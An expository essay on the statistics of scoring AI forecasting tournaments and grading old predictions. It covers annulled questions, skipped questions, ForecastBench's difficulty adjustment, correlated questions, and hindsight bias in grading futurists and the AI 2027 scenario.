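The 2025 result should stand, because OpenAI's verdict came after the deadline, when everyone knew which forecasters would benefit from cancelling the question. The organiser can report scores with and without it.

Questions with later deadlines are harder to deal with, because organisers tend to retire a benchmark when AI has nearly mastered it. Suppose 100 questions each ask whether AI will reach 90% on some test, and each has a true chance of 50%. On average, 50 resolve no, and organisers keep all of them. AI reaches the mark on the other 50, but organisers annul 30 of these because they no longer trust the test. That leaves 20 yeses and 50 noes. A forecaster who correctly said 50% on every question gets a Brier score of 0.25, while one who said 29% gets 0.20, which is better because lower scores are better. The annulments therefore reward a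 forecaster who underestimated AI.

To avoid this, the criteria can state that the published score counts even if experts no longer trust the test. They can also name a successor test and the equivalent score on it. A question about what AI can do would still need one of the broader measures, such as a council's judgment, because a discredited test measures that badly.

### Scoring before the deadlines

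People rarely wait for the last deadline before comparing forecasters. An early comparison covers only questions with early deadlines, so it rewards people who forecast the near future well and reveals little about longer-range forecasts.

The Forecasting Research Institute's ForecastBench, a running test of AI forecasters, shows that early results can be unstable. It draws some questions from forecasting sites and generates others from data series, such as interest rates or counts of protests (Karger, Chen and colleagues, *ForecastBench*, 2024). Each data question has eight deadlines, from seven days to ten years ahead. In March 2026 four Google DeepMind models ranked above the superforecasters' median on a preliminary leaderboard that covered only data questions. By mid-April three of them had fallen below it as more questions resolved, according to Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t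 Measure (Yet)*. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' work, so it has an interest in the comparison, but the reversal is documented.

The institute waits 50 days before it adds a new model to its main leaderboards, which removes only some of the noise. Its own analysis found that about 70% of the top quarter on market questions (those from forecasting sites) keep their place after 50 days.

As with LEAP's first outcomes, a question that can resolve yes early but no only at its deadline should not count until that deadline. Otherwise, the resolved questions can be heavily biased toward yes. Suppose 100 events each have a 30% chance of happening during the year, spread evenly over the months. By the end of June, about 15 will have happened, and those 15 will be the only resolved questions.

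| Forecaster | Mean Brier score on questions resolved by June | Mean Brier score on all 100 in December |
|---|---|---|
| Always 30% (correct) | 0.49 | 0.21 |
| Always 90% | 0.01 | 0.57 |

ForecastBench's first version scored forecasts on unresolved market questions against the market's crowd forecast from the previous day. This let every question count immediately, but it penalized anyone who disagreed with the crowd, including those who later turned out to be right.

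### Questions that forecasters skip

Forecasters also skip some questions. Every question in the AI Digest survey was optional, according to *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025). *An IRT forecasting model* (2017) argues that people choose questions strategically, favouring subjects they know and events that look easy to predict. Their average Brier scores then make them seem more skilled than they are.

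In *A neglected dimension of good forecasting judgment* (2017), Merkle, Steyvers and colleagues examined whether good and bad forecasters choose questions differently. They started with a statistical model that estimates each person's ability from their forecasts, extended it to include which questions the person answered, and compared it with a simpler model. Good forecasters tended to answer more questions than bad ones, and including people's choices of questions gave better estimates of ability than using the forecasts alone.

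An unanswered question is weak evidence that a forecaster lacks skill. That link could disappear if organisers rewarded people for answering more, because poor forecasters would then answer everything too. Some skipping is a good sign. For example, *Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction* (Atanasov and Himmelstein, 2023) lists how often a person skips impossible questions, which have no correct answer, among the possible signals of skill.

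An organiser can enter a forecast for each missing answer. ForecastBench's first version entered 50% on data questions and the crowd's forecast on market questions. A forecast of 50% gets a Brier score of 0.25, which is much worse than most forecasters' scores on an easy question but better than most on a question that surprised nearly everyone. If the organiser enters the crowd's forecast, a weak forecaster can improve their score by answering fewer questions. Karger and colleagues recognised that some people would find this too generous, but without it, anyone who copied forecasts from the market sites would have had an advantage. ForecastBench now enters 50% for every missing answer, and models must answer at least 95% of the questions to appear on the leaderboard.

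Another solution is to compare two forecasters only on the questions that both answered. Metaculus' *Comparing Forecasting Track Records for AI Benchmarking and Beyond* describes a 2024 tournament that used this method to compare AI bots with ten professional forecasters. One bot, mf-bot-3, ranked 40th among the bots but first in the comparison with the professionals. It had given a song a 1% chance of winning a music award, while the median bot gave it 62%, and the song won. That forecast greatly lowered its score among the bots, but it didn't count in the comparison with the professionals because they had not forecast the award.

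Comparing two forecasters only on the questions they both answered is fair to each pair but may not produce a ranking. The first forecaster may beat the second on the questions they share, the second may beat the third, and the third may beat the first.

### Adjusting for difficulty

Organisers can also estimate how hard each question was and correct for it. The simplest correction is to subtract all forecasters' average score on the question. One forecaster in a large group barely affects that average, so subtracting it doesn't give anyone a reason to misreport.

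Many studies go further and divide by the standard deviation of the scores, so that every question has the same spread. This makes the score improper, because the spread depends on the outcome. Suppose a large group splits evenly between forecasts of 5%, 10% and 20%. The standard deviation of their Brier scores is 0.109 if the event happens and 0.016 if it doesn't. Dividing by it makes the same error count about 6.7 times as much when the event doesn't happen. A forecaster who believes 10% then gets the best expected score by reporting 1.6%, according to the formula for outcome-dependent weights in the previous section.

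ForecastBench uses what its makers call a difficulty-adjusted Brier score. For data questions, the institute fits a model to all the scores at once:

score = forecaster effect + question effect + noise

The question effect is how hard a question was for everyone, and the forecaster effect is how much better or worse than average a forecaster does on any question. Suppose forecaster E answered questions 1 and 2, and forecaster F answered questions 2 and 3.

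| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 | Raw mean | Forecaster effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| E's Brier score | 0.04 | 0.20 | – | 0.12 | +0.02 |
| F's Brier score | – | 0.16 | 0.36 | 0.26 | −0.02 |
| Question effect | 0.02 | 0.18 | 0.38 | | |

E's raw mean is much better (lower), but F scored 0.04 better on the only question they share. Splitting that gap evenly gives E an effect of 0.02 and F an effect of −0.02. In the model, the rest of the difference between their means comes from the questions. For example, E's 0.04 on question 1 is the question effect of 0.02 plus E's own 0.02. These four scores fit the model exactly, with no error left over. With more scores, the model is fitted by finding the effects that minimize the total squared error.

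The comparison depends entirely on question 2. If F was lucky there, the adjustment makes F look better overall. It also assumes that F's advantage is the same on every question, which would be wrong if F were good only at hard ones.

For market questions, the institute estimates difficulty more simply, using the Brier score of the site's own forecast on the day entrants' forecasts were due. A forecaster's adjusted score is their Brier score minus the market's. The superforecasters scored 0.0830 on 57 resolved market questions and the market scored 0.1003, so their adjusted score is −0.0173.

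Difficulty also depends on when people forecast. According to the AI Futures Project, its own Daniel Kokotajlo finished 41st in the AI Digest survey but eighth among those who answered before OpenAI announced o3. People who answered later knew more, so the organisers published separate rankings for the two groups.

### Criticisms of ForecastBench's adjustment

The superforecasters answered ForecastBench's questions only once, in July 2024. New AI models have answered different questions since, so comparing them with the superforecasters depends heavily on the adjustment for question difficulty. Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger acknowledged in *How well can large language models predict the future?* that OpenAI's GPT-4.5 shared no questions with the superforecasters. The estimated gap between their scores, 0.101 for GPT-4.5 and 0.081 for the superforecasters, relied entirely on other models that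 linked the two.

In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute announced that AI models had likely reached parity with superforecasters. Good Judgment had already objected in April that such comparisons were partly extrapolated and not head-to-head. It also pointed out that the sources of the data questions were now public, so developers could train their models for those questions, while the superforecasters could not have prepared in this way in 2024. The institute has announced a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026, which would answer much of this criticism.

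Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, recalculated the scores from public data and found that the adjustment doesn't give an average forecaster the same score on easy and hard questions, as it should. Across 423,396 forecasts on resolved market questions, forecasters did much better relative to the market where it was uncertain than where it was nearly sure. The gap was 0.035, twice the superforecasters' entire advantage over the market, so anyone who gets a harder set of questions can look better without being more skilled. Among strong forecasters the gap was only 0.013, and the superforecasters had gained nothing from their mix of questions. Correcting for it would slightly improve their adjusted score, to −0.0179.

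The other problem is the published scale. Since March 2026 the leaderboard has shown a Brier Index, on which 100 is perfect and 50 is the result of always guessing 50%. To calculate it, the institute adds the average difficulty of all the questions back to each adjusted score:

index = 100 × (1 − √(average difficulty + adjusted score))

In August the average difficulty of market questions was 0.0769. The superforecasters' index was therefore 100 × (1 − √0.0596), or 75.6, down from 80.3 in April. Their forecasts hadn't changed, but the average difficulty had risen by 37% as new questions resolved. Comparing the superforecasters' April index with an AI model's August index is therefore misleading, and reports should quote the adjusted scores.

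These are reasons to be cautious about small gaps in score, but not to return to raw scores. The institute tested several methods in simulations where it knew each forecaster's true skill. Rankings by difficulty-adjusted score had a correlation of 0.91 with the true ranking, compared with 0.64 for rankings by raw Brier score.

### When 30 questions count as three

Even a complete list of questions can contain less information than its length suggests, because one event may settle many of them. Metaculus asked whether mpox would reach each of 15 countries. If the disease had spread widely, most of the answers would have been yes. Questions about AI overlap in the same way. Epoch AI suggested that one underlying ability might explain why scores on the AI Digest survey's benchmarks tend to rise and fall together.

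Statisticians describe the loss with an effective number of questions. Suppose an organiser compares two forecasters by the gap between their scores on each of n questions. Each gap has variance σ², and any two gaps have correlation ρ. The variance of the average gap is then

(σ²/n) × (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

With unrelated questions it would be σ²/n. The list is therefore as informative as a shorter list of unrelated questions, whose length is

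n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

For 30 questions with a correlation of 0.3, this is 30/9.7, or about three.

| Questions asked | Effective number if ρ = 0.05 | If ρ = 0.1 | If ρ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6.9 | 5.3 | 2.7 |
| 30 | 12.2 | 7.7 | 3.1 |
| 100 | 16.8 | 9.2 | 3.3 |
| No limit | 20 | 10 | 3.3 |

The effective number cannot exceed 1/ρ, so adding more questions of the same kind soon stops helping. Adding questions on separate subjects helps much more. If the 30 questions fall into six unrelated groups of five, with a correlation of 0.3 within each group, the effective number rises to 13.6.

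The correlation that matters is between the gaps in the two forecasters' scores on different questions, which can differ from the correlation between the questions' outcomes. If the forecasters agree about AI in general but differ on details, the gaps may be nearly unrelated even when the outcomes move together. If one expects fast progress everywhere and the other expects slow progress, the gaps will be highly correlated.

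### Weighting by question, category or cluster

An organiser can count every question equally, count every category equally, or give less weight to questions that overlap. In its 2024 tournament, Metaculus used the third method. Each question in a logically related group of N, such as whether a figure will exceed 0, 1 or 2, had a weight of

log₂(N + 1) / (N + 1)

Three overlapping questions count as half a question each, or 1.5 questions in total. Six count as 2.4 in total, and 64 questions about which team will win a championship would count as about six. A repeated question gets half weight the second time and one-third weight the third time.

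Metaculus chose the formula because it gives sensible results for small groups, but it implies some odd correlations. Its totals match those of the effective-number formula only if the correlation between related questions is 0.89 in a group of two, 0.30 in a group of six and 0.16 in a group of 64. Questions in larger groups may well be more loosely related, but an organiser who can estimate the correlation should use that estimate instead.

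The weights changed the ranking a lot. One bot rose from 13th to 6th, partly because it had done badly on three related questions about geomagnetic storms. Another fell from 18th to 36th, even though it had answered more than 100 questions.

The ten resolved AI Digest questions show how much the three methods can differ. The cluster weights below come from applying Metaculus' formula to the benchmarks and to the ratings. The last row assumes a correlation of 0.5 within each group and none between groups.

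| | By question | By category | By cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks (5) | 50% | 25% | 38% |
| Risk ratings (3) | 30% | 25% | 27% |
| Revenue (1) | 10% | 25% | 18% |
| Public concern (1) | 10% | 25% | 18% |
| Effective number of questions | 4.3 | 4.9 | 5.1 |

Suppose one forecaster beats another by 0.10 on each benchmark, ties on the ratings, and loses by 0.20 on both revenue and public concern. The first forecaster is ahead by 0.01 when weighting by question, but behind by 0.075 when weighting by category and by 0.033 when weighting by cluster. The grades for the *AI 2027* scenario also change with the weighting.

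Category weights suit readers who care equally about each subject, but they can let a single question dominate. In ForecastBench, market questions and data questions each make up half of the overall score. The superforecasters had 57 resolved market questions and 521 resolved data questions, so each market question counted about nine times as much as a data question. Cluster weights suit organisers who want to measure skill, and they make slightly better use of the ten questions. But no weighting raises the effective number of questions much above five, because the list covers only four subjects.

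Metaculus warns that once results are known, someone can usually find a scoring method that produces the winner they want, so for its next tournament it planned to set each question's weight when that question opened. Unequal weights complicate the usual ways of splitting a Brier score into parts, such as calibration, which is how well stated probabilities match actual frequencies. *Weighted Brier score decompositions for topically heterogenous forecasting tournaments* (Merkle and Hartman, 2018) addresses this problem for tournaments that mix subjects and deadlines.

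### How many questions separate two good forecasters

Telling the Future's *The forecasting proficiency test* gives the common rule of thumb that it takes about 100 unique questions to distinguish consistently accurate forecasters from lucky ones. Atanasov and Himmelstein advise organisers with enough resources to put at least 100 questions to thousands of people and pick the top 2%. This guidance is for finding good forecasters in a crowd, and ranking two good forecasters against each other takes more questions.

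Dominus gives a 95% interval of −0.0354 to −0.0016 for the superforecasters' advantage over the market on 57 ForecastBench questions. This implies that the gap on a single question has a standard deviation of about 0.065. If the gap between two good forecasters answering the same questions varies by a similar amount, telling them apart would take roughly the following numbers of unrelated questions.

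| Gap in mean Brier score | Questions for the gap to equal two standard errors | Questions for an 80% chance of detecting it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 42 | 83 |
| 0.01 | 170 | 330 |
| 0.005 | 680 | 1,330 |

An organiser needs more questions than the middle column gives, because a list of that length would reveal a real gap only about half the time. The gap in the first row is about the size of the one Bastani and colleagues reported between GPT-4.5 and the superforecasters. The gap in the last row is about the size of the one on market questions between the superforecasters and Cassi, an AI system that ranked above them in 2026. Cassi's adjusted score was −0.0220, but it and the superforecasters answered different questions, which makes them even harder to compare.

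When questions overlap, more of them are needed. If AI questions come in groups of ten with a correlation of 0.3 within each group, each group is worth 2.7 unrelated questions. Even the 170 questions in the middle row would become about 630, in 63 groups on unrelated subjects. A list about AI progress can't cover that many unrelated subjects, because the same advances affect most of them.

An organiser with a short list can still report which differences are larger than chance would produce. When Metaculus compared its bots with the professionals in September 2024, no bot had answered more than the equivalent of 47 unrelated questions in common with them. Before any correction for the number of bots tested, eight bots were significantly worse than the professionals and none was significantly better. The list was too short to show whether the other bots were better or worse than the professionals.

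## Grading old predictions after the fact

Many well-known predictions about AI appeared in essays, books and scenarios rather than on question lists, often without a probability or a deadline. Anyone who checks them years later has to turn the prose into questions, which involves the same choices that tournament organisers make in advance, but with the outcomes already known.

### Turning prose into a list

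The work has five steps, and bias can enter at each one.

| Step | What the grader decides | How bias enters |
|---|---|---|
| Collect | Which writers and which of their texts to read | People remember and reprint the texts that came true |
| Define | Which sentences count as predictions | A vague sentence looks like a prediction once some event matches it |
| Set the bar | How close is close enough | The grader already knows which near misses need rescuing |
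| Grade | Whether each prediction was right | The outcome and the writer's reputation colour the doubtful cases |
| Choose a baseline | What the record has to beat | Events that happened look easier to predict than they were |

Holden Karnofsky, then co-head of Open Philanthropy, had argued that advanced AI could make this the most important century for humanity. A common reply was that nobody can foresee technology decades ahead. *The track record of futurists seems fine* (Karnofsky, 2022) describes how he tested that reply. He wanted writers who had thought about future technology but had not become famous for being right, so he looked up the "Big Three" of science fiction: Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. He then commissioned the research firm Arb to grade their nonfiction predictions, most of which were for at least 30 years ahead.

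Arb collected 475 files, covering about a third of the three writers' nonfiction. The files aren't a random sample, because Arb used whatever it could find in digital form. Missing texts can change a verdict. Heinlein impressed Karnofsky by predicting that people would still be looking for a cure for the common cold, until Karnofsky found another text in which Heinlein had predicted that medicine would conquer it.

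Deciding what counts as a prediction is hard. In *Automating Arb's Big Three Report*, Spicer tried to have AI models repeat Arb's work on one newspaper article by Asimov. OpenAI's GPT-4o found from 6 to 17 predictions in the same text, even with its settings fixed to make the output repeatable. The newer o1 model found 12 to 17. In a typical run, the model matched 10 of Arb's 14 predictions. Two of the missing four concerned birth rates, which the model may not have classed as technology. It had probably merged the other two, about a space station and a return to the moon, with other predictions about space. Merging affects a forecaster's score because one wrong guess about space can count as one miss or several, depending on how the grader divides the paragraph.

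Hedged predictions are hard to mark as right or wrong. FT Alphaville's *Why Do We Keep Paying for Econ. Forecasts?* (2011) mentions the "40 per cent rule", a joke among economists about giving a dramatic event a 40% chance. The number is high enough to claim credit if the event happens and low enough to escape blame if it doesn't. A Brier score can be calculated for such a forecast, 0.36 if the event happens and 0.16 if it doesn't, but a grader who marks predictions only as right or wrong has to decide whether 40% was a prediction at all. Most old texts give no probabilities, so Spicer considers Brier scores inappropriate for them.

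### Knowing the answer

The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff showed in 1975 how strongly people's judgment of the past depends on knowing what happened. In one experiment, people read about an 1814 war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal and were asked to estimate, from the description, how likely each of four possible endings had been. One group of about 20 people was not told the result. Four other groups were each told that a different ending had occurred.

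| Ending | Average estimate by people who heard no result | Average estimate by people told that this ending occurred |
|---|---|---|
| British victory | 34% | 57% |
| Gurkha victory | 21% | 38% |
| Stalemate without a peace settlement | 32% | 48% |
| Stalemate with a peace settlement | 12% | 27% |

In an experiment by Fischhoff, people rated an ending 15 to 23 percentage points more likely when they were told it had occurred, although at most one of the four groups had been told the true ending. This tendency is called hindsight bias. In a second experiment, Fischhoff told people to answer as they would have without knowing the result, and their estimates were still inflated.

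Hindsight also distorts graders' judgments of how hard a prediction was. Suppose credit for a correct prediction depends on how surprising it was, measured as −ln p, where p is the probability a sensible person would have given it at the time. Correctly predicting an event with a true prior chance of 12% earns 2.12. If hindsight makes the grader think the chance was 27%, the credit falls to 1.31, a loss of 38%. Bold forecasters who were right therefore get too little credit, and those who were wrong look more foolish than they were.

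Arb rated each prediction's difficulty on a five-point scale, from things already generally known (1) to prescient claims with no trend to go on (5). After Karnofsky drafted his article, Arb lowered one correct prediction from 4 (above trend or oddly detailed) to 3 (speculative but on trend). Karnofsky disagreed, and nobody can settle the dispute now because both sides know the prediction came true.

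Forecasters' memories of their own predictions are unreliable. Baruch Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth asked students to estimate the chances of various events during President Nixon's 1972 visits to China and the Soviet Union, and later asked them to recall their estimates. When students believed an event had happened, they tended to remember giving it a higher probability than they had. Graders should therefore work only from the original, dated text and ignore the forecaster's later explanations of what it meant.

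### Where to set the bar

Ray Kurzweil is an inventor who has predicted AI's progress since the 1990s, and his record is disputed. Luu, in *Futurist predictions*, quotes the popular claim that he has been 86% accurate. That figure comes from counting 115 of 147 predictions as correct and another 12 as "essentially correct", meaning a year or two late. Without those 12, it is 78%.

Other graders were much harsher. In 2013 the researcher Stuart Armstrong asked volunteers to judge Kurzweil's 1999 predictions about 2009. About 43% of their 531 verdicts were "true" or "weakly true", and in 14% of cases they could not decide. In a 2020 follow-up, volunteers judged more than half of his 1999 predictions about 2019 plainly false. Luu's own grading put Kurzweil's accuracy at 7%, as *Dan Luu futurist prediction methods and accuracy* reports.

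These figures don't all cover the same statements, which explains part of the gap. But careful graders are unlikely to reach scores as far apart as 86% and 7% unless they also disagree about what counts as correct. There is more reason to trust Armstrong's method than the others, because neither Kurzweil nor a single critic decided the verdicts. However, people who volunteer to grade a famous futurist may have strong opinions about him.

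The State of AI Report (2026), an annual review of the field, avoids some of this by making about ten checkable predictions each year, with a one-year deadline, and never editing them. The following year it grades each one as a hit, partial or miss and publishes the reason. In July 2026 the 59 predictions from the 2018 to 2024 editions stood at 31 hits, 8 partials and 20 misses. The report has since added the ten predictions from 2025.

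The graders mark a prediction as partially correct when it was right in direction but failed one of its conditions. Under strict criteria each of these would be a miss, and the latest year's results now depend on how these predictions are scored.

| Predictions from | Graded | Hits only | Half credit for partials | Full credit for partials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018–2024 | 59 | 53% | 59% | 66% |
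| 2025 | 10 | 20% | 45% | 70% |
| All years | 69 | 48% | 57% | 67% |

2025 was the worst year on record if only hits count, but it was as good as 2023 and 2024 if partly correct predictions get full credit. The forecasters advise readers to treat those partial scores with suspicion because they are grading their own work.

Choosing a benchmark for a record like this is even harder. The authors argue that a coin flip is the wrong comparison because most of their predictions concern unlikely events, such as the collapse of a particular acquisition. This is fair, since 53% would be remarkable if such events usually happened 10% of the time. But they didn't publish probabilities, and they are now judging in hindsight how unlikely the events were. Karnofsky had the same problem with two other studies of old forecasts, which found accuracy rates of 76% and 37%. He could not interpret either rate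 without knowing how hard the predictions had been.

The State of AI Report found that many of its missed predictions came true later. In 2018 it predicted that access to Taiwanese and South Korean chip companies would become an explicit part of the US–China trade war within a year. It marked this as a miss in 2019, but by 2022 chips were at the centre of US export controls. Leaving the miss in place was right, because without a deadline almost any prediction about a long-running trend eventually succeeds.

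The details of a test can matter as much as the dates. *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) concluded that an old prediction about AI playing the card game Slay the Spire had not yet failed. AI agents could clearly play the game by then, but the prediction still stood because one prominent project had used control software highly optimised for the game.

### Forecasters who became famous for one success

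Graders usually start with forecasters they have heard of, who often became famous by correctly predicting something dramatic. Denrell and Fang (2010), in *Predicting the Next Big Thing*, argue that such a success can be a sign of poor judgment.

In their model, extreme outcomes are rare and clues are unreliable, so a careful forecaster who sees a dramatic clue predicts something less dramatic. A forecaster who overreacts takes the clue at face value, and so makes many more extreme predictions, some of which come true.

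A numerical example shows how large the effect can be. Suppose outcomes are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and call any outcome above 2 extreme, which happens about 228 times in 10,000. Each forecaster sees a clue, which is the outcome plus random noise. If the noise varies as much as the outcomes do, the best forecast is half the clue, which the careful forecaster reports. The overreactor reports the whole clue. A third forecaster has a better source, with a quarter of the noise variance, and correctly reports 80% of the clue.

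| Forecaster | Extreme outcomes predicted, per 10,000 | Predictions that came true | False alarms | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 23 | 14 | 9 | 0.5 |
| Overreacting | 786 | 145 | 641 | 1.0 |
| Better informed | 127 | 91 | 36 | 0.2 |

The overreactor has ten times as many successes as the careful forecaster with the same information, and more than the much better-informed forecaster. A grader who counts only successes will therefore rank the overreactor first, even though the overreactor is the worst forecaster of the three.

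Denrell and Fang found the same pattern in two laboratory experiments and in the *Wall Street Journal*'s survey of economists. According to FT Alphaville, they used forecasts that roughly 50 economists made between July 2002 and July 2005, and called an outcome extreme if it was at least 20% above or below the average prediction. In a 2013 interview, *"Experts" Who Beat the Odds Are Probably Just Lucky*, Denrell reports that the economist with the most correct extreme forecasts, six, missed by 41.5% on average, while the others missed by 17.4%. The most accurate forecaster in the last period was Sung Won Sohn, who had predicted high inflation after visiting a jeans maker that could not keep up with demand for its $250 jeans. He had ranked 43rd and 49th out of 55 in the previous two periods.

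The investor Victor Niederhoffer, writing on his site Daily Speculations, objected that three years of old data was too little. He also thought that the main result, a correlation of 0.53 between extreme successes and average error, was partly built into the measure. An economist whose forecasts are often far from the average will make large errors whenever the outcome is ordinary.

He is right about the arithmetic, but that is also the mechanism Denrell and Fang describe, so it doesn't justify picking forecasters by their successes. It does make the data weaker evidence about anyone's judgment. A correlation of 0.53 also leaves about 72% of the variation in error unexplained.

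Denrell goes further in the interview, saying that successful bold predictions don't signal competence at all. That seems too strong when some forecasters know much more than others, as the last row of the table shows, and staff at AI companies often know more. Someone who now collects essays by people who expected AI to prove the Riemann hypothesis in 2026 will find both well-informed people and overreactors, and only their other predictions can distinguish them. Prizes for the best single call are likely to go to what NYU Stern's *The Fallacy of the Perfect Crystal Ball* calls "a procession of cranks".

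Choosing forecasters from someone else's list reduces selection bias only a little. Luu took forecasters from Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists, according to *Dan Luu on futurist predictions*. This kept his own preferences out of the choice, but it still limited him to people who had become well known.

### How the *AI 2027* authors graded themselves

*AI 2027* came out in April 2025 and contains dated figures as well as a story. In February 2026 the AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario, published *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. The paper measures the pace of progress relative to the scenario. If an event predicted for four months after publication takes five, the pace is 80%.

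Their headline figure was about 65%, an average over categories such as benchmarks, revenue and computing power. Averaging the 15 individual predictions instead gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. These figures are higher because seven of the 15 predictions concern computing power, which grew mostly on schedule. If those seven had averaged 100%, the other eight would have averaged about 53%.

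In the scenario, AI goes from fully automating coding to superintelligence during 2027. The graders stretched the scenario's timeline after April 2025 to match the pace they measured, and the same calculation can be done with their other two averages.

| Average used | Pace | Full coding automation | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| By category | 65% | Late 2027 | Mid-2029 |
| Mean of single predictions | 75% | August 2027 | End of 2028 |
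| Median of single predictions | 84% | May 2027 | Mid-2028 |

The choice of average changes the predicted arrival of superintelligence by about a year. The authors preferred the category figure for a sensible reason: they consider compute less central than what AI can do, which they can observe directly. They also published all three numbers. Their preferred figure makes the scenario look least accurate, so a wish to make it look good can't explain the choice. However, that figure does bring the scenario closer to their own views, which had moved toward later dates during 2025.

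Some grades depended on which version of a prediction was scored. The scenario's timeline drew on METR's measure of the length of software tasks AI can complete 80% of the time, but the published graph contained an error. Progress ran at 0.66 times the predicted pace when measured against that graph, and 1.04 times when measured against a central trajectory from the model that was supposed to have produced the graph.

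Readers saw the graph, so 0.66 is the right grade for the published forecast. The 1.04 figure is more useful to someone deciding whether to trust the model, but a grader who reports only that figure lets forecasters correct their predictions after the result is known.

Grading uplift, meaning how much AI speeds up AI research, raises a similar difficulty. After the scenario came out, a METR trial suggested that AI tools had been helping programmers less in early 2025 than the forecasters had assumed. Suppose, with invented numbers, that they had thought uplift was 1.3 at the start of the year and would be 1.5 at the end, but later decided that it had really gone from 1.1 to 1.3. Uplift grew by as much as they had predicted, but by December it had only reached their original starting point, so the measured pace is zero. The actual grade was affected in the same way. Replying to a comment on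 the post, one of the graders at the AI Futures Project (2026) said that this "arguably" made the grade unfairly harsh. The grade was 17% of the predicted pace, and the grader who defended it on the blog Second Thoughts said that the low figure mostly reflected the change of starting point.

The scenario's story is harder still to grade. Its authors graded it by hand and thought most of it was on pace. They acknowledged that their account of how companies train models was already true when they published it, and that the race between the top US companies was closer than they had predicted, with a lead of up to two months instead of three to nine. But as a reader pointed out, they never defined "frequently" in their claim that companies would frequently update models, and a generous grader can nearly always count predictions that vague as correct.

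### When the list changes between gradings

*Checking in on AI-2027* (2025), an outside assessment, found the predictions in *AI 2027* for mid-2025 "substantially vindicated", though about a month late. If something expected four months after publication takes five, progress is running at 80% of the predicted pace, so this enthusiastic verdict describes much the same result as the authors' more cautious one.

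The AI Futures Project's *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) graded the scenario again in August 2026 and put progress at roughly 70% to 90% of the predicted pace. Part of the rise from 65% may be a real acceleration, but the authors had also changed the list of predictions. They removed the benchmark predictions for mid-2025, which included the scenario's clearest failure, a prediction that the best score on SWE-bench Verified would rise from 72% to 85%. It reached 74.5%. They also removed the compute predictions for late 2025, most of which had been roughly on schedule, so the net effect of the removals is unclear without scoring both the old and new lists.

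A forecaster's record should include failed predictions, so dropping old ones is the wrong way to judge forecasters, though it makes sense for measuring how fast AI is moving now. The update also shows how tempting it is to revise a question after a miss. The forecasters' largest error was about public attention to AI, as measured by a survey. They wondered afterwards whether they should have picked a better measure, because AI seemed much more prominent than a year earlier. They may be right, but they kept the survey result in the grading. They also graded as a miss the scenario's prediction that the Chinese government would consolidate the country's AI projects in mid-2026.

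This effort changed their own forecasts little. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the authors, moved his date for automated coding one month earlier because of it.

Graders can also judge a prediction too early. In *Situational Awareness*, a widely read 2024 essay, Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted that an AI company would reach $100 billion in annualised revenue by mid-2026. *How did Leopold do?* (2026) called this his clearest miss when the highest figure was $60 billion. A reader objected that Aschenbrenner was off by less than a factor of two and that it wasn't yet April. The writer agreed that the grade was harsh and changed the wording.

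*Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026), which grades the same essay, has a better safeguard because it lists the conditions under which its grades would change. Readers can then see whether a later grade follows from the evidence or from a change of mind about the essay's author.

### Questions that give away their answers

Someone who writes a question after the event can reveal the answer in it. The best evidence of this comes from tests of language models as forecasters. Researchers ask a model about events after its training data ends so that they don't have to wait months for outcomes.

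Paleka and colleagues compare grading old predictions after the fact to meeting a time traveller from 2035 who already knows the answer and asks whether people will find alien life before 2040. The answer must be yes, since nobody in 2035 could yet know that it was no. A forecaster can sometimes deduce a "no" in the same way. In 2021 it was reasonable to ask whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. If a grader already has the result in 2025, a forecaster can deduce that she didn't, because she would not have turned 100 until 2026. Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions in one published data set, and at least 10% in another, had answers that a forecaster could deduce this way.

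Questions drawn from news reports leak more information about their answers. In one such set, even simple classifiers, programs that pick up patterns in the wording, got over 80% of the yes/no answers right. Paleka and colleagues estimate that more than 90% of the questions in that set are ones nobody would have asked beforehand, such as whether a body would turn up in a trash can on a particular block of a Detroit street.

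Missing questions reveal as much as the ones included. Suppose a company closes early in 2025. In 2024, someone could sensibly have asked what its revenue would be in the third quarter of 2025, and the answer would have been zero. A question writer who starts from the news will probably never ask this, because newspapers write little about a company that no longer exists.

People who grade essays by hand make the same mistake. If an essay from 2023 says AI will transform mathematics by 2027, a grader in December 2026 might turn this into "Will AI prove the Riemann hypothesis by 2027?" and mark the prediction correct. Nobody who read the essay in 2023 would have derived that question from it, and many other questions that fit the essay equally well would have resolved no.

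The outcomes are in AI graders' training data too. A model's stated cutoff date is an unreliable guide to where that data ends. GPT-4o reported a cutoff of October 2023, but when Paleka and colleagues told it that the cutoff was November, it gave the date of a meeting between the US and Chinese presidents that took place on 15 November. They could not rule out a lucky guess, because reports of a possible visit had appeared in October. The only firm limit is the model's release date. A grader using a language model to estimate how likely an old prediction seemed at the time should therefore choose one released before the outcome and give it no web access. This could work for *AI 2027*, but not for Asimov's predictions, because there was no useful language model when he was writing.

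### Reducing the bias

To avoid handpicking texts and statements, a grader can list everything a writer published, draw texts at random, and extract every statement about the future from each one. If this yields 500 statements and the grader can check only 100, a random draw of 100 will usually give a hit rate within about 9 percentage points of the rate for all 500. The hit rate for the 100 best-remembered statements could be much further off.

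Judges should not know who wrote the statements they grade. One person can extract the statements and remove the names before others judge them. This keeps judges from favouring writers they admire, though they still have hindsight. Blinding fails for distinctive texts, because anyone who follows AI will recognise the fictional company OpenBrain from *AI 2027*. To measure how much reputation matters, an organiser can show the names to half of the judges and compare the two groups' grades.

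At least two people should grade each statement, and the organiser should publish how often they agree. Spicer's AI grader gave the same mark as Arb on seven of the ten predictions that both found. With only ten predictions to compare, the true rate of agreement could be anywhere from about 40% to 90%. Spicer had also adjusted the instructions several times to bring the marks closer to Arb's, so agreement on a new text would probably be lower. Automation still makes it practical to grade many more writers, which would help reduce the bias from selecting famous ones. Arb's project took about eight person-weeks, but five of those went to collecting texts, which Spicer did not try to automate.

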